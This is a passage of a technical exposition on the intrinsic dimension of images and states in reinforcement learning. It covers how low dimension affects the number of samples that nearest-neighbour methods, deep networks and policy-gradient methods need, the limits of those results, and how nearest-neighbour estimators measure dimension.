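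Whether the sheets look separate depends on the scale. Removing a brick changes about 48 pixels of the full screen, while moving the ball, which covers about eight, changes at most about 16. Two frames that differ only slightly in the ball's position are therefore much closer together than two frames with different bricks, so counting neighbours at short distances detects only the variables that change gradually.

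At longer distances, the bricks do look like extra dimensions. Hold the ball and paddle still, and suppose that all patterns are equally common and all bricks equally bright. A frame then has 108 neighbours that differ in one brick and 5,778 that differ in two. Going from one brick to two multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{2}$ and raises the number of neighbours within that distance from 108 to 5,886. Plotting the number of neighbours against distance on logarithmic axes gives a slope of about 11.5 between these two points, even though nothing in these frames varies gradually.

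Real play is less varied than this. Bricks do not return until the player has cleared the wall, so clearing one wall produces at most 109 patterns, and the ball usually has to remove the lower bricks before it reaches the upper ones. Different games still leave different gaps in the wall. A learner that needed new experience for every pattern could never see enough of them, however few dimensions each sheet had. It benefits from the low dimension only if it applies what it learns about the ball and paddle on one sheet to the others.

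### Noise, and pictures without a known state

The first step of the argument fails if the picture depends on more than a short list of state variables. Camera noise adds variables because the random error in each pixel acts as a separate one, as in the film of the moving square. A video playing behind the game would also add variables, whether or not they mattered to the player.

Randomness that a program generates itself is less harmful. If a game draws a flickering texture from a random-number generator with 16 bits of internal state, the texture may look like static, but those bits are part of the game's state and allow at most 65,536 patterns. Because that number is finite, the texture, like the bricks, has dimension zero at the smallest distances. At larger distances, an estimator might be unable to tell 65,536 unrelated patterns from real noise.

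Photographs don't come from a program we can inspect, but the rendering argument still applies to photographs of a fixed scene. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* uses the example of a teapot seen from different camera positions. The camera's position has three coordinates and its orientation has three angles, so its pictures of the teapot vary in at most six ways, not counting zoom, lighting or the effect of sharp edges. But a collection of photographs contains many scenes, and nobody has a short list of numbers that generates every possible street or forest.

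Evidence for low dimension across scenes has to come from the photographs. Pedersen and Lee report in *Toward a Full Probability Model of Edges in Natural Images* that earlier studies found high-contrast patches of three by three pixels concentrate along a low-dimensional curved surface that corresponds to edges. A patch has nine pixels, but a straight edge can be described with only four numbers: its angle, its offset from the centre and the brightness on each side.

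The low dimension of small patches suggests that whole images also have a low dimension, but does not prove it. An 84 by 84 image contains 784 separate 3 by 3 patches. At four numbers each, they would need 3,136 numbers, which is less than half of the image's 7,056 pixels but still a large number. The real figure must be lower, because edges continue from one patch to the next, but patch statistics alone cannot show how much lower. One can derive a game's low dimension from its program, but for photographs a low dimension remains a hypothesis that depends on measurement.

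### States the agent never reaches

The count so far includes every state a game allows, but the frames an agent learns from can have fewer dimensions. Suppose a Pong agent always keeps its paddle level with the ball. The ball's height then determines the paddle's height, so the frames have three dimensions instead of four. If the opponent plays the same way, only the ball's two coordinates remain.

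Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2023), in *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, tried to prove a theorem about this kind of restriction. They studied continuous control, in which an action is a list of $d_a$ real numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors. They argued that the states reachable under all smooth policies form a manifold of dimension at most $d_a + 1$. Holding one action for a certain time leads to one particular state, and specifying the action and the time takes $d_a + 1$ numbers.

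An agent can change its action along the way, though, which lets it move in new directions. Control theorists have long known of systems with many state variables that a single control can steer to any state. A smooth policy can follow almost any path that does not cross itself, so the limit of $d_a + 1$ seems unlikely to hold for all smooth policies taken together.

In their 2025 paper, Tiwari and colleagues make a weaker claim about the policies that neural networks learn. They assume that the state changes according to

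$$\dot{s} = g(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{d_a} a_j\,h_j(s),$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the rate of change of the state, $g(s)$ is the change that would happen with all actions at zero, and $h_j(s)$ is the direction in which action $j$ pushes the state. The policy is a network with one hidden layer. Fix a state and a moment in training, and let the policy run for a short time of at most $\delta$. The weights start out random, so there is a whole range of policies the agent might have and a whole range of states it might reach.

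The theorem applies in the limit of an infinitely wide hidden layer and a learning rate that shrinks to zero. In that limit, the states the agent reaches cluster around a manifold of dimension at most $2d_a + 1$, apart from an error that shrinks as $\delta^3$. The probability that a state lies further than a given distance from the manifold falls exponentially with that distance. The bound on the dimension does not depend on $d_s$, so it stays the same if a robot has more sensors but the same motors.

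The proof follows the state for a short time $t$ and sorts the changes by powers of $t$. To first order, the state moves by $t\,g(s)$ plus a push along each $h_j(s)$. The size of each push depends on the policy, which gives $d_a$ directions. The drift $g$ adds one more, because it traces a single curve as time passes. To second order, the actions also alter each other's effects, because one push moves the system to a state where another push acts differently. These terms contain products of two actions and could point in about $d_a^2$ directions. Tiwari and colleagues argue that in a very wide network each product stays close to its average. The second-order terms involving action $j$ then collapse into a single direction, so together these terms add only $d_a$ directions and the total is $2d_a + 1$.

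The published list of directions omits an effect of the same order. A torque changes a joint's velocity at once and its angle a moment later, because the drift turns the change in velocity into a change in position. In general, this effect contributes up to $d_a$ more directions and raises the total to $3d_a + 1$. The original figure of $2d_a + 1$ still holds for a jointed body that touches nothing, but for a different reason. The acceleration that a torque produces depends on the body's pose and not on its speed, so the directions that come from products of actions vanish, and the omitted directions replace them in the count.

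The paper is also slightly unclear about the exact count. The theorem gives $2d_a + 1$ over a range of times, while the proof sketch gives $2d_a + 1$ for one fixed time and $2d_a + 2$ for varying times. Tiwari and colleagues guess that the count rises to $2d_a + 3$ if one includes the whole course of training. In every version, the dimension grows linearly with the number of motors.

### Tests on simulated robots

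The tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. One of its standard tasks uses the Cheetah, a running robot that can move only in a vertical plane. The robot has six motors, so the bound is $2 \times 6 + 1 = 13$, while its sensors give 17 readings. That gap is small compared with the one between a few variables and thousands of pixels.

Tiwari and colleagues first checked whether the linearised network in their theory behaves like an ordinary one. A linearised network's output is linear in its weights but can still be nonlinear in the state. On the Cheetah, the difference in reward between the two shrank as the hidden layer grew, and their rewards matched throughout training at widths above $2^{15}$ (32,768) units. The theory therefore describes very wide networks well, but networks for this kind of control typically have layers of only a few hundred units.

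For the main test, they trained agents on four MuJoCo tasks, using a single hidden layer to stay close to the theory. They recorded the states from evaluation runs with several random seeds and drew ten random subsamples. They then estimated the dimension with a nearest-neighbour method, which uses the distances between close data points. In all four tasks, the estimate was below $2d_a + 1$ and far below the number of sensor readings.

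This agrees with the theorem but is only a weak test of it. Schulte and Rügamer show that the same estimator greatly underestimates high dimensions, so an estimate under the bound does not prove that the true dimension is under it. The bound also seems loose. In 2023, Tiwari and colleagues found estimates close to $d_a + 1$ on four MuJoCo tasks, which would be about 7 for a robot with six motors. A robot that has learned a steady gait repeats nearly the same cycle of poses, which would keep the dimension low even if the theorem were false.

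A toy system allows a cleaner comparison with control theory. It is a chain of $d_s$ numbers in which each number is the rate of change of the one before it, and a single control sets the rate of change of the last:

$$\dot{s}_1 = s_2,\quad \dot{s}_2 = s_3,\quad \dots,\quad \dot{s}_{d_s} = a.$$

A chain of three numbers could represent the position, velocity and acceleration of a cart. A control that varies freely over time can steer the chain from any state to any other, so the system itself does not confine the states to a low-dimensional surface. Tiwari and colleagues drew 1,000 policies at random from their family of linearised networks, ran each for 500 short steps and collected 500,000 states. They repeated this for chains of 3 to 10 numbers. The estimated dimension never exceeded 3, which is $2d_a + 1$ for a single control ($d_a = 1$).

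The longer chains are the informative ones, since a chain of three numbers cannot have more than three dimensions. A chain of ten can have up to ten, but the estimate for the networks was at most three. The sampling may have lowered this estimate. Each policy traces a curve, and with steps of only 0.01 time units, a state's nearest neighbours are often the states just before and after it on the same curve, which pulls a nearest-neighbour estimate towards 1.

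### Building the low dimension into the network

If the states do lie on low-dimensional manifolds, a network designed for such data might learn better. Tiwari and colleagues took soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and replaced one ordinary layer in each of its networks with a sparsifying layer developed by Yu and colleagues. This layer is designed for data that lie near several low-dimensional manifolds. It represents each data point with only a few active units, ideally using different units for different manifolds. The change took about five lines of code and added no trainable weights.

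Tiwari and colleagues compared the two versions on Ant, Quadruped Walk, Dog Stand and Dog Walk, with 16 random seeds each and layers of 1,024 units in both versions. The sparse version earned more reward on these tasks. The difference was largest on the two Dog tasks, where the ordinary version failed to learn. The sparse version ran about a quarter slower, at 65 steps per second instead of 90 on Ant. It also did better on two humanoid tasks, but its results varied a great deal between runs, which Tiwari and colleagues attributed to poor exploration.

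The improvement is good evidence that the layer is useful, but only indirect evidence about dimension. Nothing in the layer depends on $2d_a + 1$, and changing a layer can speed up learning for other reasons, such as steadier training. Comparing tasks with the same number of sensors but different numbers of motors would test the link to dimension more directly.

The 2023 paper used a more literal design, a narrow hidden layer with only $d_a + 1$ units, which performed as well as the usual wide network or better on four tasks. For the policy, this is less surprising than it sounds, because a policy for six motors has to output only six numbers. A layer of seven units could carry the six torques however many dimensions the states had.

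### From robot sensors to game screens

The rule about rendering extends the theorem from sensor readings to pixels. If the agent reaches an $m$-dimensional set of states, the pictures of those states have at most $m$ dimensions, or $2m$ with sharp edges. For a single picture of the Cheetah, counting the visible variables gives a tighter limit. A body in a plane has two position coordinates and one tilt angle, and the six joints add six more angles, so the picture varies in at most nine ways, ignoring sharp edges, whatever the agent does. The theorem's 13 can be the tighter limit only for a frame stack, which also shows velocities.

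Applying the theorem to Atari games is harder. An Atari action is a choice from a list, so there is no $d_a$ to put into the formula. The Farama Foundation's software offers a continuous version in which an action is three numbers, two for the joystick and one for the fire button. But the software converts these numbers back into the ordinary moves, so a small change in them usually has no effect, and setting $d_a = 3$ to get a bound of 7 is questionable. The theorem also assumes smooth motion, while a game is full of collisions and objects that appear suddenly.

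Other assumptions limit the result even for robots. The state has to change deterministically, and the analysis covers only short times after a fixed starting state. Tiwari and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the exact value of its actions during training, which real agents have to estimate. They expect some of these assumptions can be relaxed but have not yet shown this.

The data an agent learns from may spread over more dimensions than its final behaviour, because the agent explores during training. The estimates for the MuJoCo tasks come from evaluation runs, in which agents normally act without deliberate randomness. During training, the same agents add random disturbances to their actions to discover better ones. A sequence of random disturbances is a control that varies freely over time, and such a control can steer the toy chain to any state.

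## Why the samples needed depend on intrinsic dimension

Even if a game's screens vary in only a few directions, the learner still receives 28,224 numbers, without any indication of which directions those are. Simple methods still benefit from the low intrinsic dimension $d$, because the number of examples they need grows exponentially with $d$ but depends much less on the number of inputs $D$. The proofs assume that the function to be learned changes gradually, that the data cover the relevant images and that a computer can find the best fit, and a game can violate each of these assumptions.

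### Averaging over nearby examples

Suppose a learner has $n$ examples, each with an image $x_i$ and a noisy label $y_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$. For a game, $f(x)$ could be the value of the situation on the screen. To estimate $f$ at a new image $x$, the learner can average the labels of the examples whose images are within distance $h$ of $x$. This estimate has two sources of error.

The bias comes from averaging over images that differ from $x$. The function $f$ has smoothness $b$ if it changes by at most a constant times $r^b$ between two images a distance $r$ apart. For $b = 1$, this is the Lipschitz property already assumed for the rendering map. The bias is then at most about $h^b$.

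The variance comes from the noise. If the images spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface of moderate size, the ball of radius $h$ contains about $nh^d$ of them, and averaging $m$ labels divides the noise variance by $m$. Ignoring constants, the expected squared error is

$$h^{2b} + \frac{1}{nh^d}.$$

Shrinking the ball reduces the bias but leaves fewer examples to average. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the bias term allows a radius of $h = \varepsilon^{1/b}$, and the variance term requires $nh^d = \varepsilon^{-2}$ examples in the ball. Together these give

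$$n = \varepsilon^{-2}\,h^{-d} = \varepsilon^{-(2 + d/b)}.$$

The formula is the cell count behind the curse of dimensionality, with $d$ in place of $D$, multiplied by the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples each cell needs to average out the noise. For an error of 0.1, it gives the following numbers of examples.

| Dimension | $b = 1/2$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^6$ | $10^4$ | $10^3$ |
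| 5 | $10^{12}$ | $10^7$ | 30,000 |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^7$ |
| 28,224 | $10^{56{,}450}$ | $10^{28{,}226}$ | $10^{14{,}114}$ |

With $b = 1$ and five dimensions, the learner needs about ten million examples, coincidentally the number of frames on which the 2013 Atari agents trained. With 28,224 dimensions, the task is impossible at any of these levels of smoothness. On a smooth surface, a smoothness $b$ above 1 also describes the derivatives of $f$. To benefit from it, the learner must fit a slope or a polynomial in each ball instead of a plain average. If the labels contain no noise, one example per cell is enough, and the learner needs only 100,000 examples for five dimensions and $b = 1$.

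Sharp edges can raise the dimension without raising the number of examples needed. For the moving white square, pixel distance grows as the square root of the shift, which raises the dimension $d$ from 2 to 4. But a function that changes in proportion to the shift changes in proportion to the square of the pixel distance, so its smoothness $b$ rises from 1 to 2. The ratio $d/b$ stays at 2, so the number of examples needed doesn't change. The hundredfold increase calculated earlier applies to functions that change in proportion to pixel distance. The two effects cancel only if the data are dense enough for neighbouring squares to overlap.

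### Nearest neighbours adapt without knowing the surface

Choosing the best radius $h$ seems to require knowing $d$. A nearest-neighbour method instead fixes a number $k$ and averages the labels of the $k$ closest examples, however far away they are. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the ball that holds $k$ of $n$ examples has a radius of about $(k/n)^{1/d}$. This works without locating the surface, because all the examples already lie on it.

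Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a theorem for Lipschitz functions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the squared error at a point is at most

$$\frac{1}{k} + \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d}.$$

The best choice is $k = n^{2/(2+d)}$, which gives a squared error of $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. For $d = 5$ and ten million examples, the method averages 100 neighbours and has an error of 0.1, as in the table. Kpotufe also proved that no method can achieve a better rate for all Lipschitz functions. That limit depends only on how fast the share of data in a ball grows with its radius.

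The best $k$ still depends on $d$, and Kpotufe knew of no guarantee that a finite sample would reveal $d$ exactly. His rule chooses $k$ without estimating $d$. For each new image, the learner increases $k$ and measures the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour. The variance falls roughly as $1/k$ while the squared bias can grow as $r_k^2$, so the learner stops when these two quantities are about equal. In a game with one square in one room and two in another, it would therefore adapt to the lower dimension in the first room, and the higher dimension of the second would not increase its error there.

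The ambient dimension does not vanish entirely from the guarantees. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) gives an error of $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$ for general smoothness, which is the same rate as above, but its theorem requires

$$k \ge 2^8 \cdot D \,\log^2(4/\delta)\, \log n,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For a frame stack and a failure probability of 5 per cent, $k$ has to be about three billion, and $n$ larger still. A requirement that grows in proportion to $D$ is far milder than an exponential one, and the constant is probably very pessimistic. Still, the theorem guarantees nothing for a data set of ten million frames.

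### Deep networks

Neural networks do not predict by looking up stored examples, so the rate for them needs a separate proof. In *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved that a suitable ReLU network reaches the same rate, needing about $\varepsilon^{-(2+d/b)}$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. The units in a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged.

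Their proof builds a network in stages. One part identifies which patch of the manifold contains the input. Another projects the input onto a plane that touches the patch, which leaves $d$ coordinates, and a third approximates the function in these coordinates. The number of weights grows as $\varepsilon^{-d/b}$, plus terms that grow only slightly faster than $D$. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the older theory for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs usually shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives $D = 150{,}528$. For an error of 0.1 and $b = 1$, the older theory requires about $10^{150{,}530}$ photographs.

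Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, reached a similar result by writing the function as two steps,

$$f = (f \circ \gamma^{-1}) \circ \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ turns an image into its $d$ local coordinates and $f \circ \gamma^{-1}$ computes the answer from them. The early layers of a deep network can represent the first step and the later layers the second. For the moving square, $\gamma$ would find the position of the square, and the rest of the network would be a function of two numbers. Training aims only at correct answers, so the network never has to reconstruct the manifold as a separate task.

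These proofs require somewhat more knowledge than the nearest-neighbour rule, because the size and sparsity of the network have to suit $d$, as Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*. In practice, researchers can try several sizes and compare them on held-out data. Banerjee and Sarkar propose a hybrid that trains a small network on only the $k$ nearest neighbours of each new input, and they prove that it reaches the best possible rate in $d$ at each point. In a one-dimensional test on a curve that oscillates rapidly near one end, the best local version had a median squared error of 0.003, against 0.023 for one network trained on all the data. This shows the benefit of fitting locally, but not that the method works on inputs with thousands of pixels.

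### Dimension and scaling laws

If cells on a $d$-dimensional surface determine how many examples a learner needs, they might also determine how large its network must be. Researchers have found that the error, or loss, of a well-trained network often falls as a power of its number of weights $N$:

$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that $\alpha$ is about $4/d$. Suppose the network cuts the surface into cells of side $s$ and fits a linear function in each. It then needs about $N = s^{-d}$ weights. A linear fit to a smooth function is off by about $s^2$, so the squared error is about $s^4$, or $N^{-4/d}$. Halving the loss therefore takes about 2.4 times as many weights when $d = 5$ and nearly 6,000 times as many when $d = 50$.

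They tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The measured dimension closely matched $4/\alpha$, including the factor of 4. For language models, the known exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90. This is consistent with the theory because $4/d$ is only a lower bound on $\alpha$, and a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. For instance, if the function is a sum of separate parts, only the part with the highest dimension should determine $\alpha$, and they confirmed this with student networks.

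Because the bound is off by a factor of almost two in the exponent, it is a poor guide to how much a larger network will help. Sharma and Kaplan also measured $d$ in the last hidden layer of trained networks. That layer keeps mainly what the task requires, so its dimension can differ from that of the raw images, and researchers can measure it only after training. The best evidence for the formula therefore comes from artificial tasks in which the experimenter sets the dimension.

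### From labelled examples to reinforcement learning

An agent has no list of correct values to average. It has to estimate them from rewards, and its own actions determine which screens it sees. Shen and Yang (2021), in *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation*, carried the nearest-neighbour argument over to deterministic environments. Their method estimates the value of a new pair of situation and action, $x$, from the stored pairs $x_i$:

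$$\hat{Q}(x) = \min_i \left\{ Q(x_i) + L \cdot \text{distance}(x, x_i) \right\}.$$

The added distance makes the estimate optimistic for unfamiliar pairs, so the agent tries them. The average shortfall per episode over $K$ episodes shrinks as $K^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the combined dimension of states and actions. At $d = 5$, halving the shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. The result holds for pixels if the rendering map neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a constant factor. This condition fails if two states look the same, for example when they differ only in the ball's velocity, which a single frame doesn't show.

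Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for deep networks in a 2023 paper. An earlier conference paper by the same group covered only policy evaluation, estimating the value of a fixed policy, while the 2023 paper also covers improving the policy. It treats the observations as states on a $d$-dimensional manifold, with a finite set of actions and a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise.

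Their algorithm, neural policy mirror descent, resembles the widely used method PPO and trains two convolutional networks in turn. The first, called the critic, estimates the cost of each action under the current policy. Its label for a state is the immediate cost plus a suitably scaled cost from one randomly chosen later moment. This label is noisy but correct on average, so training the critic is an ordinary regression problem. The second network, the actor, then learns new action preferences that combine its old ones with the critic's estimates. The number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, and the last rounds need the most data. The total therefore grows as

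$$\varepsilon^{-(d/\alpha + 2)},$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the smoothness of the environment and is at most 1. This is the local-averaging rate with $\alpha$ in the place of $b$. Earlier bounds for deep value-based methods had $D$ in the exponent.

Each actor learns from the previous actor and critic, so roughness could build up from round to round. Ordinary regression does not have this problem, and much of the proof deals with it. Xu and colleagues prevent the buildup by restricting both networks to functions that are Lipschitz apart from a small allowed error.

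No method can remove $d$ from the exponent when estimating value functions in general. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (Shah, Song and colleagues, 2020) lists a lower bound of about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ samples for estimating a Lipschitz value function with continuous states and finitely many actions. The rate of Xu and colleagues matches this bound when $\alpha = 1$. Learning a good policy might still take less data than estimating the value function accurately, since the agent only has to rank its actions correctly. Xu and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible.

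### Numbers in the full bound

Write $p = d/\alpha + 2$ for the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$. The full bound, without logarithms and some constants, is then

$$\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p} \cdot \frac{|A|^{p/2+1}\, \kappa^{2p+1}\, C_\nu^{p/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{4p+2}}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $C$ is the largest possible cost per step. The coefficients $\kappa$ and $C_\nu$ measure how well the data cover the states that matter, and both are at least 1.

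If the discount factor is 0.99, $d = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, then $p = 7$ and the factor with $\gamma$ is $0.01^{-30}$, or $10^{60}$. Of the 30 powers, 28 come from the accuracy that the regressions need, one from the number of rounds and one from the steps taken to collect each sample. With 18 actions, the factor $|A|^{4.5}$ multiplies this by about 450,000, and an error of 0.1 multiplies it by another $10^7$. It is arguably fairer to measure the error relative to the largest possible total cost, which is 100 times the cost per step, but even a relative error of 0.1 leaves a factor of $10^{53}$ before counting the actions.

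Real agents need far fewer samples than this bound suggests. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, using images as input. With their discount factor of 0.98 and their choice of $d = 4$, and taking $\alpha = 1$, the factor involving $\gamma$ alone is about $10^{44}$, yet 8,192 samples per round were enough for nearly perfect play. The bound therefore explains why extra pixels need not greatly increase the amount of data required, but it does not explain actual training times.

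The experiment tests that trend by changing the resolution. The averages below come from five runs with 8,192 samples per round, and the highest possible reward is 200.

| Picture | Numbers per picture | Best reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 × 75 | 4,500 | 200.0 | 187.6 |
| 3 × 40 × 150 | 18,000 | 199.1 | 194.1 |
| 3 × 60 × 225 | 40,500 | 196.6 | 189.1 |

Multiplying the ambient dimension $D$ by nine hardly changed the results. Xu and colleagues write that each increase in resolution multiplies $D$ by four, but the second multiplies it by only 2.25. They also changed the filters in the network's first layer with the resolution, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of $D$. Because every picture shows the same cart and pole, the test gives no evidence that performance depends on the intrinsic dimension $d$. Testing that would require tasks with different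 numbers of moving parts.

### When the value jumps

In Pong, a player can lose a point because the ball is one pixel too low for the paddle to reach. That frame looks almost the same as one in which the paddle just reaches the ball. The value function therefore jumps between these two nearby images, so it is not Lipschitz.

The error added by such a jump depends on how many images lie near it. Averaging over a radius $h$ produces large errors only within about $h$ of the boundary between hitting and missing. If the images in that region make up a share $h$ of the data, they add about $h$ to the mean squared error, where a Lipschitz function would add $h^2$. This is the same as lowering the smoothness from 1 to 1/2. In the table for local averaging, that raises the number of examples needed in five dimensions from $10^7$ to $10^{12}$.

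Neural networks may cope better with jumps. Banerjee and Sarkar cite work by Imaizumi and Fukumizu showing that networks can adapt to functions that are smooth except for jumps along smooth boundaries. But these guarantees are for the average error, and Banerjee and Sarkar warn that an estimate can be very good on average but badly wrong in a small region. A Pong agent, for example, loses a point if it makes a mistake in the region around the paddle's edge.

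Xu and colleagues make a smoothness assumption that excludes most games. They require that taking the same action in two nearby states leads to similar probability distributions over next states. They measure similarity by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. In a deterministic game, two slightly different states normally lead to two slightly different next states. Each next state has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so the total variation is 1 however close the states are. Randomly repeating the previous action doesn't help, because the possible next states still differ.

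They acknowledge this problem with the example of a point rotating around a circle, where the value function can be smooth even though the condition fails. They also expect the condition to hold in physics simulators such as MuJoCo, but a deterministic simulator fails it for the same reason as a game. The proof could instead assume directly that the value functions are smooth, but this would have to hold for every policy the agent tries during training. A policy that switches abruptly between actions can create jumps in its own value function.

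Pixel distance can also give weight to the wrong features. Removing a brick in Breakout changes about three times as many pixels as moving the ball, so a nearest-neighbour method favours frames with the same bricks over frames with the ball in the same place. A network can learn to give the ball more weight, which the nearest-neighbour rate does not account for.

### States the data do not cover

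The derivation assumed that the examples are spread evenly across balls of radius $h$. But an agent collects its own data, and it may rarely see the situations that matter most. If only one frame in a thousand shows the last stage of a game, learning that stage takes about a thousand times as many frames in total as it would if every frame showed it. Kpotufe's bound includes this effect because it depends on the share of the data near the point where the estimate is made.

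Xu and colleagues assume that the game can start in any region of the state space. The coefficient $\kappa$ compares how often the best policy visits a state with how often the game starts there. For five dimensions, the bound on the number of samples includes a factor of $\kappa^{15}$, so a $\kappa$ of 10 multiplies the bound by $10^{15}$. An ordinary Atari game starts from one fixed screen or a few, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound gives no finite number of samples. Starting training episodes from a wide range of positions would help, but this requires a simulator that allows it.

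Low intrinsic dimension cannot make up for missing data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, treats coverage and structure as separate factors that multiply each other. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot improve its coverage. If the recordings leave out situations that the best policy would reach, then without further assumptions, no amount of data from the same source guarantees a good policy, however simple the game's structure.

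### When the best fit is hard to find

The theorems about networks assume that training finds the best-fitting network of a given size. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) showed that finding it can be infeasible even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve. The curve in the paper winds through a $D$-dimensional cube and passes close to exponentially many of its corners. It follows a Gray code, an ordering of the corners in which each differs from the next in only one coordinate, so the curve never has to bend sharply.

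The functions to be learned are parities, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain coordinates is odd or even. A network with a single hidden layer can compute them. But changing any one of the relevant coordinates flips the answer, so a guess that gets most of these coordinates right does no better on average than a random one, and an algorithm has no partial success to improve on. Kiani and colleagues proved that any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of $D$. Gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights, usually learns this way.

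The local-averaging result doesn't apply to this curve because it assumed a surface of moderate size. The curve's length grows exponentially with $D$, and so does the number of examples needed to cover it. Kiani and colleagues also proved that learning is feasible when a number of samples polynomial in $D$ can cover the manifold, because the learner can then copy the answer from the nearest example. In their experiments, networks learned from 1,000 examples on a ten-dimensional sphere, whatever the ambient dimension. On the winding curve, the networks succeeded only when the ambient dimension was small, even with fresh examples at every step.

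A game with a few moving objects is closer to the sphere, because each position has a limited range. Breakout is a less clear case, because the positive result allows many separate pieces only if their number does not grow too fast with $D$, and each extra brick doubles that number. A score that depended on whether the number of remaining bricks was odd could be very hard to learn from pixels. But the real value function depends more on how many bricks are left and roughly where the gaps are, and removing one brick usually changes it only a little.

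There is no proof either way for ordinary training. Xu and colleagues assume that the computer can solve each regression under their smoothness restriction, and they note that little is known about whether gradient descent does so. Banerjee and Sarkar describe a 2025 result that gives some reason for doubt. Liang and colleagues showed that the solutions where gradient descent can stably settle suffer from their own curse of dimensionality. If that curse depended on $D$ even for data on a low-dimensional surface, training would lose much of the advantage that the statistical theorems imply.

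## How intrinsic dimension is estimated from a set of images

The number of examples a learner needs depends on $d$, which has to be estimated from the images themselves. The usual way is to find each image's nearest neighbours and work out which dimension best explains their distances. This works well when $d$ is small but gets worse as $d$ grows, and recordings of gameplay break its assumptions in several ways. Newer methods estimate $d$ from a trained image generator, and can give much higher values for the same images.

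### The maximum-likelihood estimator

An image $x$ has $k$ nearest neighbours at distances $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k$, in increasing order. If the number of images within a distance $r$ of $x$ grows as $r^d$, each of the $k-1$ images closer than $T_k$ has probability $u^d$ of lying within a distance $uT_k$, for any $u$ between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, about a quarter of them lie within half of $T_k$. In ten dimensions, only about one in 1,024 does, so nearly all the neighbours are almost equally far away.

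Levina and Bickel (2004) chose the $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. In the derivation that Schulte and Rügamer give, each fraction $u_i = T_i/T_k$ has the probability density $d\,u_i^{d-1}$. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the joint density is

$$(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log u_i.$$

This is largest where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero, which gives

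$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

When the neighbours are at nearly equal distances, the logarithms of the distance ratios are small, so the estimated dimension is high. The formula assumes that the density of images is constant and the surface is flat out to the $k$-th neighbour.

The estimate at a single image is noisy, so Levina and Bickel averaged it over all images. MacKay and Ghahramani (2005) pointed out that maximising the likelihood of all images together requires averaging the inverses $1/\hat d(x)$ and then inverting the result. Local estimates of 4 and 12 then combine to 6, instead of their ordinary average of 8. The correction matters most when $k$ is small. Under the assumptions above, $1/\hat d(x)$ is correct on average, but $\hat d(x)$ is on average $(k-1)/(k-2)$ times the true dimension, which is a third too high for $k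 = 5$.

### The two-neighbour estimator

Density is more likely to be roughly constant, and the data roughly flat, within a smaller neighbourhood. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents TwoNN, an estimator that uses the smallest neighbourhood that works. It needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

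The ball that reaches to the nearest neighbour has a volume proportional to $r_1^d$. The shell between the two neighbours has a volume proportional to $r_2^d - r_1^d$. If the points fall independently and with constant density, these two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The chance that one such volume is more than $R$ times the other is $1/(1+R)$. With $\mu = r_2/r_1$, the ratio of shell to ball is $\mu^d - 1$, so the chance that the distance ratio exceeds $\mu$ is

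$$\frac{1}{1 + (\mu^d - 1)} = \mu^{-d}.$$

The formula does not depend on the density, so the density may differ between regions as long as it is nearly constant around each point. The formula also implies that $\log\mu$ is $1/d$ on average, so the estimate of $d$ is the inverse of the average of $\log\mu$. This is the maximum-likelihood estimator with $k = 2$ and the correction of MacKay and Ghahramani.

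Suppose five images have these ratios.

| Ratio $r_2/r_1$ | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 1.05 | 0.049 |
| 1.40 | 0.336 |
| 1.15 | 0.140 |

The logarithms add up to 0.843 and average 0.169, so the estimated dimension is $1/0.169$, or about 5.9. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of images, which is 2.7 here and would be 0.06 with 10,000 images.

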